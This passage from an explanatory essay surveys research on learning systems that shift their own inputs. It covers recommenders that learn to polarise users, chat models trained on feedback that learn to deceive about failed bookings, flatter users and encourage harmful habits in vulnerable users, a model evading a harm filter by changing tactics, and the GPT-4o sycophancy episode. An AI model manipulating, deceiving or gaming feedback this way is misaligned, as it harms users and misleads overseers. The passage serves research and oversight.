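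*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which taking one box gives a reward of 10 or 0 and taking both gives 15 or 5. The higher reward in each pair becomes more likely the more often the agent's policy takes one box. Adding 1 to each reward in the dilemma test and multiplying by 10 gives the same four rewards. Cooperating in that test corresponds to taking one box, and the agent's previous move takes the place of the prediction.

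A myopic Q-learner behaves somewhat like an evidential reasoner, because it records how much reward came with each action, whether or not the action caused it. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent follows evidential decision theory if it faces a series of similar problems of this kind and repeats what has worked well. REINFORCE is closer to causal decision theory, because the effect of the previous move cancels out of its expected update.

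The comparison with evidential reasoning is only partly accurate. Once the agent's policy is fixed, its next action is drawn independently of its previous one, so even an evidential reasoner who knew the policy would expect defecting to earn 1/2 more. The Q-learner's correlation between successive actions arises because its preference changes over time and it pools rewards from before and after each change.

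Bell and colleagues prove a related limit on learners that assign values to actions. If such a learner explores less and less, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, in which every action taken is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and to defect in the dilemma. The theorem does not cover the experiment, where exploration stayed at 10 percent, but it fits the result that the ten agents never settled on cooperating and kept switching between long cooperative runs and short lapses.

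Selection among whole learners fits the evidential description better. PBT compares policies, so it favors an established cooperator, which gets a reward of 0, over an established defector, which gets −1/2. Bell and colleagues note earlier results in which learners that assign values to policies converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

None of these learners reasons about its past selves, but a more capable agent might. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 reward now but takes away 10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present episode could reason that its predecessor thinks as it does, so if it doesn't press the button, its predecessor probably didn't either. It would then give up 1 but avoid losing 10, leaving it 9 better off. *Non-myopia stories* points out that myopic training would normally select against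 this reasoning, because pressing the button always gives more reward in the current episode. This is the same pressure that makes REINFORCE defect.

### What a discount factor of zero leaves open

Setting the discount factor to zero removes future rewards from the learner's update, but the rewards that remain still depend on what the learner did earlier. If it cannot observe that dependence, it can learn to give up reward now for a better state later, as if it had planned to. An agent that observed its previous move would estimate rewards separately after cooperating and after defecting, and would find that defecting gives more immediate reward in both cases. A recommender cannot make separate estimates for everything it has changed in its readers, because it never observes their trust or beliefs directly.

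This possibility is easy to overlook when there is no outer loop. In the discussion of *Non-myopia stories*, the post's author wrote that nobody, to their knowledge, had shown non-myopic behaviour without meta-learning. A reader pointed out the Q-learning result, and the post now mentions it. An engineer who relies on myopia therefore has to check both how far ahead the algorithm looks and how it assigns credit for its rewards.

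## Recommender systems that change their users

The unit tests reduce ADS to one or two numbers. To study the effects of selection in a more realistic setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Its recommender is a small neural network that predicts which article a user will click, given the user's type. The network learns by gradient descent on its immediate errors, so its own training does not optimize for later ones.

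### The simulated news service

Each user type x has a loyalty g(x), which determines how often users of that type visit, and an interest W(x, y) in each type of article y. At every step the simulation draws a user, the recommender puts one type of article, ŷ, in the top position, and the user clicks an article according to their interests. The recommender picks ŷ at random using its predicted click probabilities, so it usually shows a type with a high predicted chance of a click. The softmax function turns loyalties into shares of visits and interests into chances of a click by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the sum of the results.

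The simulation then changes the user in two ways:

g(x) ← g(x) + 0.03 × W(x, ŷ)

W(x, ŷ) ← W(x, ŷ) + 0.003

The first update makes users come back more often if the top article interests them (covariate shift), and the second makes them more interested in whatever they see (concept shift). After the second update, the simulation rescales all the interests of that user type so that their squares add up to 1. Neither update depends on what the user clicked.

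Suppose all loyalties are 0, so each type makes up 10 percent of visits. A sports fan arrives with an interest of 0.8 in sport, 0.6 in politics and 0 in everything else, and the recommender shows politics. Loyalty rises by 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018, which lifts sports fans' share of visits from 10 to 10.16 percent. Interest in politics rises to 0.603. The squares of the interests then add up to about 1.0036, so the simulation divides both interests by 1.0018, leaving politics at 0.602 and sport at 0.799. The fan has become slightly less interested in sport without seeing anything about it. After about 63 such recommendations, the two interests would be equal.

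Changes like these can make prediction easier. A user with one dominant interest is more predictable than a user with several, and if only one type of user visits a site, the recommender only has to learn that type's habits. But as Krueger and colleagues stress, the shift is built into their experiment, so the experiment can only test whether selection makes the shift faster or larger.

### What selection added

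"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" compared populations of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training (PBT), in 20 trials with matching random seeds. Each recommender had its own copy of the site, and all copies started with the same users. Every ten steps, PBT replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. It did not change the learning rates, so the two conditions differed only in the copying of parameters.

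With PBT, accuracy rose sooner, the user base and the users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The researchers measured the change in interests by the angle between each type's initial and current interests, and the change in the user base by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. Going from ten equally common types to one gives the maximum divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, so PBT mainly affects how fast the user base changes.

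Faster shift doesn't by itself establish an incentive, because some of it could be a by-product of better predictions. A recommender that learns quickly shows people more of what they like, which raises their loyalty sooner. The researchers therefore also compared recommenders trained with and without PBT at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT caused less shift below about 60 percent accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong recommenders can pick up the incentive that PBT reveals. A simpler explanation for the result below 60 percent is that PBT reached each level of accuracy in fewer steps, so users had less time to change. The extra shift above 60 percent is stronger evidence of an incentive because it appeared despite that shorter time.

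However, the 60 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the published formulas. They keep interests so small that even a user with a single interest would click on it only 23 percent of the time, and no recommender could be right more than about 24 percent of the time, whatever the user's interests. The simulation presumably used a sharper rule for clicks than the one in the paper.

The results also depend on the types of user being about equally common at the start and on the rate of covariate shift (0.03 above) being higher than the rate of concept shift (0.003). Krueger and colleagues conjecture that concept shift has to be gradual because it forces a recommender to revise its predictions, whereas a change in the audience only requires it to be accurate about different people. If interests change too quickly, the outer loop may have no stable advantage to select. Their proposed remedy,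 context swapping, did not noticeably reduce the shift here, probably because the copies of the site grew too different from one another.

### Training for long-term engagement

A recommender trained on long-term engagement, unlike a myopic one, is rewarded for later clicks, so a recommendation that the user doesn't click can still have a high value if it makes them click more afterwards. The recommender can find such delayed gains without an outer loop or an accidental correlation between past and present actions.

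Companies have legitimate reasons to want recommenders trained with reinforcement learning. *RecoMind* (2025) argues that training on short-term responses works well at first but can produce narrow and repetitive content. It describes a way to move existing recommenders to reinforcement learning, a transition it calls costly and risky, and reduces the cost by using a company's existing prediction models to simulate users. A policy trained on simulated users can learn to exploit a change in people only if the simulator reproduces that change.

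In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied what a long-term recommender could learn if its users change. They define *user tampering* as a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions as part of a policy to maximise engagement over time. They object that Krueger and colleagues used PBT and a simple network, which do not represent the reinforcement learning methods in current recommender research.

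Their causal model starts from two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The model therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's actual opinions, which the recommender never observes and which its recommendations can alter. This gives a path from action to reward:

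recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → reward

The diagram admits an incentive to influence opinions under the graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if influencing opinions would raise the expected reward, which roughly corresponds to the incentive being present. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in some situation, it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have led it to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

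That second definition may be too broad. Suppose seeing right-wing posts makes left-wing users keener on left-wing ones. A myopic recommender trained on such users would learn that those who have seen many right-wing posts are likely to be receptive to left-wing ones. It would not have learned this without the effect, so it meets the definition, even though it only responds to changes in its users and gains nothing from causing them.

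### How the recommender learned to polarise its users

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user has a separate probability of clicking on each type of post. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for each of the other two. The population also includes a moderate left user, a centrist and two right-wing counterparts. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a *polarisation factor*, capping the probability at 0.75. Right-wing users who see left-wing posts become more likely to click on right-wing posts in the same way. Centrist users' probabilities do not change.

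Kasirzadeh and Evans make the factor random, with an average above 1. To see what the recommender stands to gain, suppose that it is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user only left-wing posts earns 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. A right-wing post earns 0.3 fewer clicks when it appears but adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on every later left-wing post, so it pays for itself after eight of them. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones earn

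7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95

clicks. A myopic recommender would never make this sacrifice. Even over an endless series of recommendations, it pays only if the discount factor is above about 0.88, and the study used 0.999.

The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning in its basic form, with a table of values instead of a neural network, because this version provably converges to the best policy. The recommender didn't know which user it had, only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked. For left-wing users, it learned a policy with three phases:

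1. In roughly the first quarter of the series, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts and used the clicks to identify the user.
2. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, despite their low chance of a click.
3. In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing posts to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

The recommender did the reverse for right-wing users and followed the centrist's existing preferences. It treated four kinds of user that were not in its training data in the same way, including two with more extreme views than any in the original population. Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it several times and got a similar policy each time.

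They also tested a cruder recommender that chose at random for the first ten steps and then kept to the source that had done best. It earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training converged on the manipulative policy even though a nearly equivalent one was available. But the cruder recommender polarised people too. On average, a third of its random choices came from the opposing side, and three such posts would raise the strong left user's probability from 0.4 to 0.53 if each multiplied it by 1.1. The comparison therefore does not show how well a recommender could do if it left its users unchanged. The small difference in reward also suggests that a learner with noisier data and millions of users might fail to find the policy with the higher reward.

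The simulation shows that ordinary reinforcement learning will learn to influence users in this way when doing so increases reward and is simple enough to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it is less useful for understanding how tampering would appear on a real platform. They recommend testing deep Q-learning, more sources, longer series and users whose interests also change for other reasons.

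### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

A recommender engages in *user tampering* when it changes its users so that they click more. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this has a different causal structure from *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with its own reward and for which researchers have proposed several remedies. In the standard reward-tampering problem, the reward function has a correct setting that the agent cannot change. The agent has only an estimate of that setting, and can corrupt the estimate so that easy outcomes appear valuable. A recommender's reward function, by contrast, is fixed and explicit, such as one point per click. The recommender alters how the world responds to its actions, because the user is part of its environment. There is also no untouched setting to recover, since the user's actual opinions have changed.

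Three of the remedies they consider require that the hidden setting not influence what the agent observes next. A recommender cannot meet this condition, because the user's hidden preferences determine the clicks it learns from. Removing that link would remove the incentive, but it would also leave the recommender unable to make suitable recommendations.

A fourth remedy would reward the recommender according to a separate model of the user's preferences instead of their clicks. This model would be hard to keep up to date without letting the recommender influence it. If someone developed an interest in politics on their own, a recommender scored by an outdated model would keep withholding political articles. To avoid this, engineers would have to distinguish natural changes in preference from induced ones. Proposals to penalise preference shift directly face the same problem.

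### What field experiments have found

To conclude that a real platform exploits ADS, we need evidence that its feed changes users, that this change raises the score on which the platform trains, and that training selected the ranking policy for that reason. A randomised comparison of two feeds can test whether the feed changes users, but it provides much less evidence about the effect on the score and almost none about why training selected the policy.

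The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that neither showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources nor showing them fewer reshared posts reduced polarised attitudes. Another of the experiments replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which lowered engagement but had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

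Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a reason why turning an algorithm off might have no effect even if turning it on does. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X (formerly Twitter) to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching in both directions. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people normally differ from one another.

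| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

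Affective polarisation, the degree to which people feel more warmly towards their own party than towards the other, did not change in either direction, but switching on the algorithm did change opinions on current issues. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one. Republicans and independents appear to account for the effects, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

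The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who later turn the algorithm off keep following the accounts it led them to, which may explain why switching it off changed so little. A smaller group let a browser extension record their feeds, including what the chronological feed would show them after seven weeks. The share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for users who had been on the algorithmic feed than for those who had not. Since the accounts people follow largely determine what X's algorithm can show them later, this is evidence of ADS in a deployed system.

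The two directions of the experiment involve different people, though. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues found that these differences did not explain the asymmetry, but unmeasured ones, such as a stronger desire for control, might.

### Experiments that rerank the feed

Other researchers have changed the ranking themselves, using browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi and colleagues (2024) did this on X for ten days in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their extension identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and moved them up or down the feed. Affective polarisation rose by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale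 of feelings towards the parties when users saw more of these posts, and fell by about as much when they saw fewer.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and broader test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned participants to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or adding news from reliable and politically varied sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, whereas in recent decades it has widened by an average of 0.6 points a year.

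The effect is small. Only three of the ten main outcomes that the researchers had registered in advance changed significantly. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The experiment could not test what would happen if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, but Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction, partly because their extension could not alter feeds on phones and partly because creators would adapt what they post.

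The ranking that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the most of the five. This seems to conflict with the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, which assumes that posts from the opposing side always polarise users. They based that assumption on earlier experiments in which exposure to opposing views had polarised people. Both findings can be right, because the first is about feelings towards parties and the second about clicks on posts from the user's own side, but the simulated effect cannot be relied on to occur with a real recommender.

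These experiments support the claim that feeds can change users, at least modestly and for some attitudes. They also show that the effect depends on the platform, the outcome measured and what the comparison feed contains.

### Whether the change pays, and whether training selected it

In the study of X, the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted opinions, but the new opinions may not have caused the extra engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and such posts may hold people's attention whatever they believe. To test whether the change in opinions increased engagement, researchers would have to show the same feed to users whose opinions the algorithm had changed and to comparable users whose opinions it had not, then compare how much each group used X.

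Stray and colleagues also recorded how long participants used each site. The alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. If platforms always gained from polarising people, rankings that reduced polarisation should have lowered active time on all three. But this measurement has the same limitation, because different posts can change how long people stay without changing their attitudes.

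Users may also resist changes to their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. Suppose a user's original opinion is 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the platform always recommends content at 1. In a version of the model without social influence, each click sets the user's next opinion to a weighted average of the original opinion, the current one and the recommendation. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a user who always clicks ends up at 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Now suppose the user halves their probability of clicking whenever their opinion is more than 0.2 from where it began. Every click takes them past that limit, so their probability of clicking falls towards zero, and the platform loses clicks by changing their opinion. The model is theoretical, and people may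 not notice gradual changes in their own views.

None of the field experiments tests why a platform's ranking has the effects it does. X's algorithm may promote conservative posts because it predicts more engagement with them, because of choices by the company, or for some other reason. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. Outsiders also often don't know what score a platform uses to rank posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop with experts from seven major platforms, discusses the trade-offs between engagement and other ranking signals.

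A browser extension with no access to the company's data produced rankings that kept desktop users on X for longer, so X's own training either had not found such rankings or was optimizing for something else. Likewise, an incentive to change users could exist on a platform even if its training has not found it.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement increased both the audience's polarisation and its consumption of ideologically extreme content. Since the researchers chose the ranking rule themselves, the experiment does not show that a learning algorithm would choose it because of these effects.

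A company could investigate this by training two recommenders on the same records, rewarding one only for the next click and the other for engagement over several months, and comparing their effects on randomly assigned users. Estimating preference shifts before deployment could reduce the risk to those users. The company would also have to examine how it chooses between trained recommenders. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so choosing based on a six-month trial could favor recommenders that change their users, even if each was trained only on the next click.

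## Language models trained on user feedback

A chat model such as ChatGPT can influence people more directly than a recommender can, because it writes to them. To build one, engineers train a large language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it write replies that people rate highly. People cannot rate every reply, so engineers usually train a separate reward model to predict the ratings. Paid annotators traditionally supplied these ratings, but companies now also use feedback from their own users, such as thumbs-up clicks, emoji reactions and return visits. This feedback costs companies nothing to collect, but the model's earlier replies may already have changed the users who give it.

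### Where the loop closes

Within a conversation, each reply becomes part of the model's next input, along with whatever the user writes in response. A reply that flatters or misleads the user can therefore affect ratings several turns later. Whether training rewards this depends on what it scores. If it scores only a single reply to a fixed conversation history, earlier replies get no credit for later ratings, and the incentive to influence the user's later state stays hidden, as it does for a myopic recommender. If training adds up the ratings from the whole conversation, it rewards an early reply for putting the user in a generous mood, which reveals the incentive. In intermediate cases, engineers score a single reply by what the user does next. For example, a reward model that predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes gives the reply immediate credit for influencing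 that decision.

A model's responses can also affect its inputs in later conversations. A person may return next week with different beliefs or habits, and some chatbots store notes about earlier chats, which change the model's input even if the person has not changed. Training that treats each conversation separately cannot link next month's rating to today's advice. It could link advice to users' later behavior if the company scored retention, meaning whether users keep coming back.

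Even without such a score, a model's past influence on users can affect its training. Suppose months of praise have taught some users to expect it, and they now give plain answers low ratings. A reward model trained on their ratings will learn that praise scores well, but not that earlier praise is part of the reason. The myopic Q-learners that cooperated with their past selves made a similar error by crediting their current move with a reward that depended on earlier moves.

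A feedback loop also forms across versions when conversations and ratings from one version's users help train the next. Each version adapts to users as the last one left them, without accounting for its own influence, as in the repeated retraining studied in performative prediction. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticise the standard approach of training against a frozen reward model because it treats people as a fixed source of feedback, although they adapt once the system is in use. However, many companies also compare finished versions on live users. The results include each version's effects on its users during the test, so the comparison can reveal an incentive that the training of each version hides.

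### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chat model learns when some users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single replies labelled good or bad, so it does not need people to compare two replies to the same message. Each round had four steps:

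1. The current model talked with simulated users, starting from a sample of about 128,000 prepared situations.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad.
4. KTO made the replies in the good conversations more likely and those in the bad ones less likely.

They used four settings:

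| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, which the user cannot see | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The question gives away the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

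When all the simulated users rewarded such replies, the model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned them too.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers also tested a mix of two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Vulnerable users, described in their background notes as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, rewarded such encouragement, while the others, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while advising the rest properly.

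Some invented ratings show why a small minority can matter so much. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. With 2 percent of users vulnerable, the average ratings are

sound advice for everyone: 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94

encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

encouragement for vulnerable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

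Targeting raises the average by only 1 percent, which a company could easily take for a harmless improvement. But the conversations rated 9 rank above all the others, so they all enter the top sixteenth and become examples for the next round.

The model could identify vulnerable users without being told they were gullible. In populations where half the users were vulnerable, the researchers made the vulnerable users prefer red and the others blue, and the model learned to use favourite colour as the cue. When the opening messages were identical and the model could only learn about users by talking to them, it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

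### Attempts to prevent the behaviour

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), but those tests had barely detected the problem to begin with. When the model targeted only 2 percent of users, its scores were the same as before training, presumably because the test questions rarely contained the cues that triggered the behaviour.

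They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This filter often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter was worse at recognising this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

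### How much of this is a change in the user

Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming* and distinguish it from *feedback tampering*, in which a system changes people more deeply and lastingly, for instance by altering their values. The distinction matters for ADS because a system can game feedback without first changing the user. In therapy talk, each conversation consisted of a single reply to a user who already wanted encouragement, and the model exploited a weakness in how that user gave ratings.

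The setting with advice on actions comes closer to ADS. There, the first reply affected whether the user tried the harmful activity, and users who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate later replies more highly. Suppose a warning earns 7 and leaves a 20 percent chance that the user tries gambling, while playing down the risks earns 6 and raises the chance to 80 percent. The next reply earns 10 from users who gambled and 6 from those who did not. The average ratings over both replies are

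warning: (7 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6) / 2 = 6.9

playing down the risks: (6 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) / 2 = 7.6

Training on the first rating alone would favour the warning. The researchers instead ranked whole conversations and treated every reply in the top-ranked ones as a good example, so the first reply got credit for the later rating. The training procedure therefore revealed an incentive for ADS within a conversation.

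However, Williams and colleagues had built in the link between harmful acts and better ratings, and they acknowledge that this link is unrealistic. The simulated users also did not return in later rounds, so the experiment could not show a model's influence on the same person building up over weeks. Training on conversations of up to ten steps did not make harmful behaviour significantly more common than training on one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not test that prediction.

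### Feedback from real users

Later work at Meta shows that training on real users' feedback also produces unwanted behaviour, though so far it has been milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the heart reactions that people left on about 0.1 percent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts per version.

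| Version | Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still writing.

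This supports the claim by Williams and colleagues that user feedback is easy to exploit, but it is not evidence of ADS. People who liked a warm farewell probably liked one before the experiment, and ending conversations early seems a poor way to make users dependent. However, the researchers found the problem by reading replies and looking at overall rates, which would probably have missed behaviour aimed at 2 percent of users.

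Han and colleagues propose using the reward model to decide which versions of the chatbot to release. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average prediction on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions among live users. This test gives a version no credit for changing users, because its replies don't affect the prompts. Han and colleagues also suggest training on user retention in future. Retention would measure more of what users value, but training on it would also reward a chatbot for making people more dependent on it.

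### Live tests as an outer loop

Little is publicly known about how companies tune chatbots for engagement. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that as of mid-2026 researchers still knew little about how companies shape a chat model's character. The most detailed account comes from Meta, which lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta collected conversations with each new version, trained the next one partly on them, and compared that one with the current version in a seven-day trial.

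These trials, known as A/B tests, randomly assigned each user to one of two versions. The company measured engagement breadth (the average share of days on which users were active) and engagement depth (the total activity of those who used the service at all). Seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased engagement, raising breadth by up to 8.8 percent and depth by up to 19.4 percent.

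Reinforcement learning scored only single replies to fixed conversation histories, which hides the incentive to influence users later in the conversation or on another day. In the A/B tests, however, a version would score better if it made people more likely to return the next day. The tests play a role similar to population-based training, but this is only an analogy. Nie and colleagues did not test whether versions won by changing users or just by pleasing them. Engineers made each new version deliberately, and eight comparisons leave far less room for selection than the thousands in a simulation.

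A one-week test also favours versions with immediate appeal. As with weekly selection among recommenders, a version that slowly forms a habit in its users would tend to lose, even if it would win a longer test.

Selecting on engagement can also correct a model that exploits its reward model. The reward model trained on user conversations scored Meta's twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually high rate, but engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent in the live test. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably, and they afterwards limited how far training could push it. The live test revealed the problem because users became less active, so it would not have detected a version that raised engagement by making people dependent.

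*CharacterFlywheel* also contains signs of ADS that could occur even if users didn't change. Chat models imitate the style of the conversation so far. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. If the company deployed that model and trained the next one on its conversations, those conversations would contain more emojis for the next model to imitate. In another test, training on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6 percent more engagement depth than training on conversations with older versions. The conversations a model has to handle therefore seem to depend on which version is in use, but this could be because the model's own messages have changed.

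### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

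Before release, the update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

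Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

The episode shows that comparing versions by user approval may not correct a model trained on user approval. At Meta, the reward model and the live test gave conflicting results for the twelfth version, which exposed the error. At OpenAI, the more agreeable model scored better on both the thumbs ratings and the A/B test, probably because both measured how much people liked its replies.

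It is much weaker evidence of ADS. People who already enjoy agreement can rate an agreeable reply higher without changing at all. OpenAI's accounts contain no measurements of whether the update changed what users believed or how they rated later replies. OpenAI did report that the memory feature, through which past conversations can affect later ones, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that the feature did so generally.

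One proposed remedy could increase the incentive for ADS. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This may discourage flattery if people tire of it. Trivedi and colleagues argue more generally that the harder a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the faster people adapt and the pattern disappears. But a longer-term score also rewards slower kinds of influence. For example, a user who has come to rely on the chatbot for every decision may return daily and report being satisfied.

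Press reports suggest that return visits already influenced OpenAI's choice of models in 2025. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had reportedly raised concerns about that spring's model, but others overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, covering the same investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. If so, OpenAI was selecting versions on a score that a version could raise by changing its users, whether or not any version won for that reason.

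The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases suggest that a chatbot can seriously harm some users, but without a comparison group they cannot show how often it causes a crisis. The April update also cannot explain all of them. According to The Star's reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

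### Whether users change over weeks

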